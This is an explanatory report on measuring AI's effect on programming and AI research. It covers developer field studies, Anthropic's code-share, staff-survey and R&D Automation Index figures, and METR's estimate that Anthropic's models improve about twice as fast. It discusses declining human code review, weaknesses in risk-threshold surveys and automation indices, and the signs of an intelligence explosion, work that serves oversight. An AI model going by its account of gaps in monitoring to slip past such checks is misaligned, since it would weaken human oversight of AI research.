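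The main estimate was that AI multiplied developers' output by about 1.5. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain was associated with heavier use later. The rest of the company-wide increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026. Some of it may also have come from AI, for example through automated code review, so AI's total effect could lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because productive developers may use AI more. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects of adopting AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

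The developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. But monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

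Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company therefore doubled its output per developer partly by having people check less of it. The share of changes that were reverted stayed steady, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. This is weaker evidence about lasting quality, because developers may not notice a bug for months and may fix bad code without reverting it.

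### From lines of code to downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They followed the developers' work from individual lines of code to published software. They also compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that work on their own.

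The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had not. They took the comparison developer's activity from the same week one year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a published version of a program.

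| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a developer | Agents on their own | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× |

Developers changed 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits, but published only 30% more releases. AI code may be more verbose, which could explain part of the increase in lines but would not by itself create more commits or releases. People also tend to adopt new tools when they are busy, which could explain some of the increase. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if that increase came entirely from busyness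 rather than Docker, busyness could explain an increase of about 23%, but not 180%.

These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so they overstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a broader sample that included light users. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had increased code contributions by only 3.6%.

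Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

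However large *A* becomes, this factor never exceeds about 1.6. If the formula is applied five times, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases, then releases increase by only about 9% even with an unlimited supply of code. The 228% increase in code measured for autocomplete is already enough to produce almost all of that increase in releases. Agents raised releases by more, which the researchers attribute to agents' help at later stages. The model is very simplified, and developers who save time writing code could spend more time reviewing it, which would raise the limit.

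The researchers also looked at what happened after software was published, using data from four marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't increase in any marketplace. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

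The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so a better one may replace another. The marketplace data leave out software that companies write for their own use, and they would miss most improvements to existing apps. The large increase in marketplace apps did not bring more use, but that does not mean AI-assisted programming had no value.

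### Why speed, output and value differ

AI can increase speed on a task, volume of output and value by different amounts because it changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 38 of them on her usual work, where AI doesn't help, and two on an interactive chart of her data that would have taken 40 hours without AI. Her week's work would have taken 78 hours without AI, so she appears almost twice as fast. But she wouldn't have spent 40 hours on the chart. If the chart is worth as much to her project as four hours of her usual work, she has produced as much value in 40 hours as she would have in 42 hours of her usual work, a gain of 5%.

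METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed to overstate AI's benefit on balance, although it can understate the benefit when AI lets someone do valuable work they could not have done without it.

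Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave values of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

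More output can also create work for other people. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 surveyed code reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A programmer who saves an hour by submitting unchecked AI code may add two hours to a reviewer's work, in which case the project loses an hour even though the programmer's speed and the number of pull requests both rise. Measuring only the programmer's time misses this loss, while counting releases captures it if the extra reviewing delays them.

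### Better models and larger gains

If productivity follows capability, people who already use AI should become more productive when a better model appears. The two field studies differ on whether this happened. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. The gain in their commits declined and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but increased sharply when Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025. In the other study, He and colleagues examined the releases of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found no clear increase in the output of AI users relative to non-users after any of them.

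The second result is imprecise because only 36 developers at the company worked without AI after the release of Opus 4.6. The comparison would also miss any benefit to non-users, such as better automated reviews. But the company's developers also changed how they worked and used AI far more over the same months, so it is hard to attribute the rise in output to the models alone. A better model may raise productivity only after people learn to give it larger tasks and change how they check the results.

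### What these studies can show about AI research

AI research involves a lot of programming, so these studies are relevant to one part of researcher uplift. AI companies might gain more from AI coding tools than the developers in these studies did, because they have newer models and can afford to use them heavily. Much of their code may also be recent, and He and colleagues found a 44% gain in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. But researchers must also choose experiments, wait for computing power and interpret results, so even instantaneous programming would have a limited effect on the speed of a whole project.

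Human review may also be declining in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted ones was about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors differently. Among "fleet operators", a group with much more automated work, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Less review lets a company merge code faster, but a hidden error in an experiment can misdirect later research.

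A randomised trial inside an AI company could measure how much AI speeds up particular research tasks. Measuring AI's effect on research as a whole would require counting useful results, such as improvements that go into the next model. A company makes relatively few of these, and several people usually contribute to each, so a trial might take too long to detect even a large effect. Counting code or experiments would be quicker, but AI can increase both without producing more useful findings. Anthropic's figures on its own code, covered in the next section, have this limitation.

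METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed in their staff surveys and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people who do the work. Repeating the same questions would show whether the perceived gain keeps growing. Respondents in METR's own survey estimated the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers suggest growing benefits, but nobody has measured whether people have become better at judging them since the 2025 trial.

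These methods would become less useful during an intelligence explosion, as AI contributed more and more to research. A trial needs people who will work without AI, and a field study needs colleagues who don't use it for comparison. Both groups are already small. The results also take months to appear. METR reported its second trial six months after it began, and He and colleagues published their results about three months after their data ended. If the pace of AI progress were doubling every few months, such studies would describe an earlier stage of that progress by the time they were published.

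## Anthropic's internal measures of automated research

An AI company's own researchers, unlike the programmers in these field studies, use its new models before release, and their work goes into the next models. During 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its code Claude writes, how much more its staff think they produce with AI, and how much of its research and development (R&D) Claude leads. None of these figures directly measures researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output. Estimating uplift from them requires assumptions that affect the estimate as much as the figures do.

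### How much code Claude writes

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the other code includes files that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

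The share of code Claude writes does not show how much more work gets done. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those 100 lines, output has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, output is five times as large. Claude's share is 80% in both cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

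Output per engineer is more informative. It stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code a day. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. The choice matters a little because output had already begun to rise in 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who analysed the figures in July 2026, uses 2021–2024 as the baseline and puts output at 2.5 times that level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

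If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as before 2025 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the old output. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing rather than typing, so Claude or automatic generators probably wrote much of that 20% too.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

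### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa's method for converting code into researcher uplift uses a production function, a formula that economists use to calculate output from the quantities of its inputs. The inputs here are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The simplest common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *C*<sup>*β*</sup> × *N*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

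- *Y* is the value of the research.
- *C* is the amount of code.
- *N* is the amount of non-coding work.
- *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI.

We can measure *Y*, *C* and *N* as multiples of their levels before AI, so all three start at 1. If *β* is 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles the output, while doubling only the code multiplies output by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4.

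Suppose AI gives no help with non-coding work, so *N* stays at 1. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of

8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.83.

Kwa chose 50% for the coding share because it was roughly the median answer people gave when asked what was reasonable. The uplift depends heavily on this share. It would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. It falls below 2 if the share is under a third. Anthropic might be able to narrow this range using old calendars and work records.

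AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made researchers 1.3 times as productive at that work, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, like left and right shoes. They are substitutes if one can take the other's place, like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas function fixes a middle position between these cases. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, lets us vary it:

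*Y* = (*β* × *C*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *β*) × *N*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. Nobody knows the right value for AI research.

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most valuable research, so they change how they spend their day when coding gets faster. The extra code can therefore still be valuable even with strong complements. The table shows what would have to be true for researchers to produce eight times as much code at different values of *σ*, again assuming that they spent half their time on code before AI.

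| *σ* | Coding speed | Share of time spent coding | Non-coding work | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 1.9× | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 1.7× | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 1× | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 0.34× | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 0.10× | 3.07 |

If coding and non-coding work are complements (*σ* = 0.5), researchers would move most of their coding time to other work, because more code is of little use without more ideas and analysis. To produce eight times the code in the remaining time, they would need AI to make coding 23 times as fast. The time moved out of coding would let them do 1.66 times as much non-coding work. Since *ρ* is −1, the uplift is 1 ÷ (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66), or about 2.75.

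If coding and non-coding work were substitutes (*σ* = 2), they would spend most of their time on code because it had become the most productive use of that time. Coding would need to be only 4.8 times as fast, and non-coding work would fall to about a third of its old level. Here *ρ* is 0.5, and the uplift is (0.5 × √8 + 0.5 × √0.34)<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.91. The uplifts in the two cases differ by only 6%, even though they would divide their time very differently.

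This stability is partly a coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, raising *σ* by one unit changes the natural logarithm of the uplift by about

*β*(1 − *β*) × (−ln *M* + (ln *M*)<sup>2</sup>/2),

where *M* is the increase in code. The second bracket is zero when *M* is e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If engineers merged 30 times as much code as before, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 at *σ* = 0.5 and 8.5 at *σ* = 2. The conversion would therefore become much less precise if Anthropic's code output kept growing.

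The assumption about how researchers use their time is also questionable. Under Amdahl's law, which corresponds to perfect complements (*σ* = 0), researchers who used to spend half their time coding would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence against such strong complements, but it could instead mean that researchers write a lot of code that does not help their research.

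### Wordy and barely useful code

AI probably speeds up writing throwaway scripts more than writing code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assuming that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If researchers had spent half their coding time on each, low-stakes code would be about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times, and the uplift would be 2.5. For other plausible mixes, the uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7.

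These estimates treat a new line of code as equivalent to an old line of the same type, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI added about 1.8 times as many lines when they had access (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic, its engineers produce only about 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra lines, and the model with two types of code gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and later Claude models do not seem much wordier, so most of the increase since then must have another cause.

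Researchers may also write code that is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. People would rarely do such work by hand, but it still has some value if they chose rationally to spend time on it. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast, the result should be worth at least 1/25 as much as the core code the person could have written by hand in the time the task would have taken without AI. But people don't always choose rationally, since coding with AI can be fun and a company may encourage it.

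The corrections for wordiness and low value multiply together. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and half of what remains is worthless, the eightfold increase is really a 2.7-fold increase, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is only 1.6. Code for Anthropic's products also adds to the count without speeding up AI research.

The average also hides differences between engineers. If one engineer in ten merged 62 times as much code as before and the other nine merged twice as much, the average increase would still be eightfold. Applying the formula to each engineer separately gives an uplift of 7.9 for the first and 1.4 for each of the others, which averages about 2.1 across all ten.

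After considering these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by measuring how its researchers divide their time and by having people judge a sample of merged code for length and usefulness.

### From researcher uplift to faster AI progress

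Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Greenblatt accounts for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* with another Cobb-Douglas function:

research speed = uplift<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>,

where compute means the computing power available for experiments, again as a multiple of its starting level. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.8, times as fast. To double the speed of research, the uplift has to reach 2<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 3.5.

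Doubling the pace of AI progress takes even more, because models also improve when companies spend more compute on training them. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Only the first part speeds up with research, so

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3.

| Researcher uplift | Research speed | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
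| 1.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 2.83 (from eight times the code) | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 3.5 | 2× | 1.7× |
| 4 (the median answer of Anthropic's staff) | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 5.3 | 2.5× | 2× |

The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. With an exponent of 0.3, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.4 times as fast, and doubling research speed would require an uplift of 10. With 0.7, that uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, and doubling would require an uplift of 2.7. The formulas describe research effort per unit of time, so they don't account for the possibility that each discovery makes the next harder to find.

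Research can speed up a great deal before AI's own contribution doubles its speed. Kwa considers a case in which compute grows eightfold in two years while the uplift reaches 3.5. AI would double the speed of research and the extra compute would multiply it by about 2.5, making research about five times as fast. A safety threshold that counts only AI's contribution would only just be reached at that point.

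In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. The next section examines METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, reported for the Associated Press by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

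### What staff mean by four times the output

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams about their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

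Greenblatt objected that the figure, as Anthropic first published it in the model's system card, did not make clear what "productivity" meant. It could refer to several quantities:

- *Serial labour acceleration*: AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, at a multiple of their normal speed.
- *Parallel labour acceleration*: AI is as useful as multiplying the number of employees, with the same mix of skills.
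- *Current work acceleration*: without AI, the company would take that many times longer to repeat last week's work.
- *Share of work*: AI does a certain fraction of the tasks or writes a certain fraction of the code.

Serial acceleration is the same as researcher uplift. A company would gain much less from four times as many people than from a fourfold serial acceleration, because some steps have to follow one another. Current work acceleration can be much higher than uplift, because last week's work includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick. Anthropic's later description of the poll excludes projects that people would not otherwise have done, but not extra low-value tasks within a project.

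Greenblatt himself estimated, with low confidence, that the serial acceleration was about 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the acceleration had really been fourfold, his median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3, mainly because he would have learned that AI was already much more capable than he had thought.

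Greenblatt also questioned Anthropic's statement that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Ten times the survey's answer is 40, which in his formulas would make research 7.6 times as fast and AI progress more than five times as fast. He estimated that an uplift of about 5 would double the pace, and he understood the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require about 8. He argued that if Anthropic has a model that gives a much higher number, it should publish it or let outsiders review it. The number matters because a company that expects doubling to require a 40-fold uplift would see little cause for concern at fourfold.

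METR's own survey gives a rough idea of the possible exaggeration. Its median multiple for value was about half to two thirds of its median multiple for speed. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed would mean 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. That range includes Kwa's central estimate but supports it only weakly, because METR's respondents were also guessing.

Greenblatt thinks surveys could still be among the best sources of evidence on models that the public cannot use. He would rather survey employees who understand and have thought about the different definitions than a representative sample, ideally through an outside organisation.

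### The survey behind the February risk report

Anthropic used an earlier survey to support the argument in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Most of the company's tests for this had become too easy, so it relied mainly on the answers of 16 staff members. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the model's tools.

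The lowest likelihood respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes this as a significant problem. If all 16 respondents had believed there was a 40% chance, they would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

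The questionnaire's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Its opening said that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people initially gave answers that implied a higher chance. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which gave no reason to suspect strong pressure. But because Anthropic followed up on only this kind of answer, someone who misread the question and answered "unlikely" would have had no such opportunity to correct the mistake.

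One of the five participants never directly answered the clarified question, but Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR criticised this as counting a missing response as a negative one. METR also doubted that employees could judge how much a model might improve with better tools, especially if they had spent little time with the model.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in an important field. The survey alone would not have convinced METR. Anthropic's staff can use later models before anyone outside the company, so Anthropic would not have months of public experience to draw on when it had to make its decision.

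### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. The index does not rely on people's own sense of how productive they are. It rates each kind of work from AL0 to AL5, on a scale adapted from one that Epoch AI applied in June to more than sixty research tasks.

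The job of finding out why a training run keeps crashing illustrates the levels. At AL0, an engineer reads the logs and tests possible fixes without AI. At the next levels up, the engineer might ask Claude to explain an error message or work through the possible causes with it. At AL4, the engineer tells Claude to find and fix the fault, and Claude does most of the work while the engineer supervises. At AL5, Claude does the whole job without human involvement.

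Anthropic describes a real case that seems close to AL4. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It organised them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its bottom tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

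| Part of Anthropic's AI research | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads the work | under 1% | about 26% |
| Claude works fully autonomously | – | none |

In August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. The index counts only tasks that reach AL4, so its rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that research became 26 times as automated in any useful sense. Suppose that in February an engineer still had to make one small decision halfway through each of 25 out of 100 kinds of task. If a better model could make those decisions itself, all 25 would move to AL4 and the index would jump from zero to 25%, even if the engineer saved only a few minutes per task. Many small improvements below AL4 would leave the index unchanged.

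The index does not measure speed either. If Claude did 26% of the work instantaneously and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The actual speedup also depends on how much Claude speeds up the work it does not lead and how much time people spend supervising the work it leads.

A larger weakness is that Claude both gathers the evidence and rates it. Using a separate model as the judge keeps the first from grading its own report, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes. Claude may also overlook human contributions that leave little or no written record. Agents' work is logged in detail, but a researcher may spend an afternoon deciding which experiment to run and write down only one sentence.

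AI judges can be far too generous, as the one for the Remote Labor Index was, but a Claude judge in one of Anthropic's experiments did not simply favour AI. It compared the next steps that models suggested in real research sessions with the steps researchers had taken. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher's step had been strong. The judge could see how each session had turned out. No check that good is available for deciding whether Claude led a task or only collaborated on it.

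The engineers who did the work could rate a random sample of tasks, which would show whether Claude's ratings are systematically too high. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures such as this one.

### Internal data and an intelligence explosion

Claude's share of Anthropic's code has little room left to rise, so it could not show an acceleration. The automation index has more room to rise and comes out sooner than most economic data. Anthropic published the August figures in September. In an intelligence explosion, we would expect Claude to lead most of the work and to do a growing share of it autonomously. But companies could reach that stage without an explosion if a shortage of computing power or the difficulty of finding new ideas kept the pace of progress steady.

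An explosion could also begin while the fully autonomous share was still zero. METR made a related criticism of the February risk report, which treated the lack of full automation as sufficient evidence of low risk. If AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, research could go many times faster even if people still chose the overall direction. To detect that, Anthropic would need to track how quickly its models improve and how much of the improvement comes from AI, as well as how much work Claude does.

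## METR's 2026 assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure directly how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, which the share of Anthropic's research carried out by Claude does not show. METR used internal data that included scores for unreleased models. It judged that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication, so outsiders can partly check the faster pace but have to trust METR about its cause.

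### How METR measured the pace

The method compares two slopes of a capability index:

acceleration = points gained per year after a chosen date ÷ points gained per year before it.

If an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 29, the ratio is about 1.9, so the company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in almost two. The ratio does not show why the pace changed, so METR needed other evidence, such as records of hiring and computing power, to estimate how much of the change came from AI.

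The assessment used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An unreleased model has no launch date, so it is placed on the same timeline as the public models by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's design. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's records of benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and training compute. Anthropic also shared measurements from each main stage of training and forecasts of a future model's performance. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not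 ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

### From 1.1 to 2.9

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

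The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. The shape alone can make a large difference. Suppose a company's best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 73% the next and 95% the year after. In percentage points, the gains are 23 and 22, so progress has not sped up. On the logistic scale behind the Epoch index, the second gain is about twice as large as the first. On a scale that assumes task difficulty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is about 1.7 times as large.

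METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing this kind of assumption, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The choice of scale should have little effect on the measurement of a sudden change of pace if we compare models just before and just after it. But METR's two periods together cover more than two and a half years, so we have to use the scale to compare models of very different ability.

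When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case those low scores account for part of the apparent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other developers' scores could then make the best older models look more capable than they were, and 1.4 would be too low.

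METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for a period before late 2025, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the strongest models the hardest to measure.

The overall judgement of about 2 therefore does not follow from the index alone. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

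### A single jump at Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, the first of which was Mythos Preview in April 2026, are a larger class of model than its Opus models. A one-time increase in size could raise the index without changing how fast it rises afterwards. For example, if an index normally gains 15 points a year and a new class of model adds 8 points at once, the index gains 23 points that year. This looks like an acceleration by a factor of about 1.5, but the index gains only 15 points the next year.

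The public models alone fit this explanation fairly well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models rule it out, because their capabilities continue to rise steeply after the jump. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

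The jump and the faster pace could both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data quite well. If Anthropic's researchers needed time to benefit from Mythos Preview, the steeper slope should begin later. With a ten-week delay, the new slope was 1.69 times as steep as the old one.

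These fits use very few models. Two of the unreleased ones share their dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add little independent evidence about the trend. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one.

### A training method that arrived late

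The best public scores had already begun to improve faster in 2024 because of reasoning models and the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train them. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. In a comment on METR's findings in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but it did by a similar amount in late 2025. Since the pace roughly doubled once at each company, Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

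Epoch AI's public scores, discussed earlier, are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It then rose by about 23 points a year, 1.6 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone means the rate could be anywhere from 17 to 29 points a year. Anthropic caught up with the leaders and overtook them, but the record among all developers did not visibly accelerate. It rose by a steady 15 points a year over roughly the same two periods.

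Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break in METR's analysis. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic didn't use the method on a large scale, or didn't use it well, until considerably later.

Future scores could help separate the two causes. If a new training method caused the acceleration, Anthropic's index should keep rising at its new rate, or slow down as the method's benefits run out. If AI's help with research caused it, the index should rise faster as the AI improves, and other companies with similarly capable models should speed up again too. One year of scores is not enough to show which is happening.

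### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first increased. Both can be true because a new method might start an acceleration, and growing AI assistance might keep progress fast as the method's effect fades.

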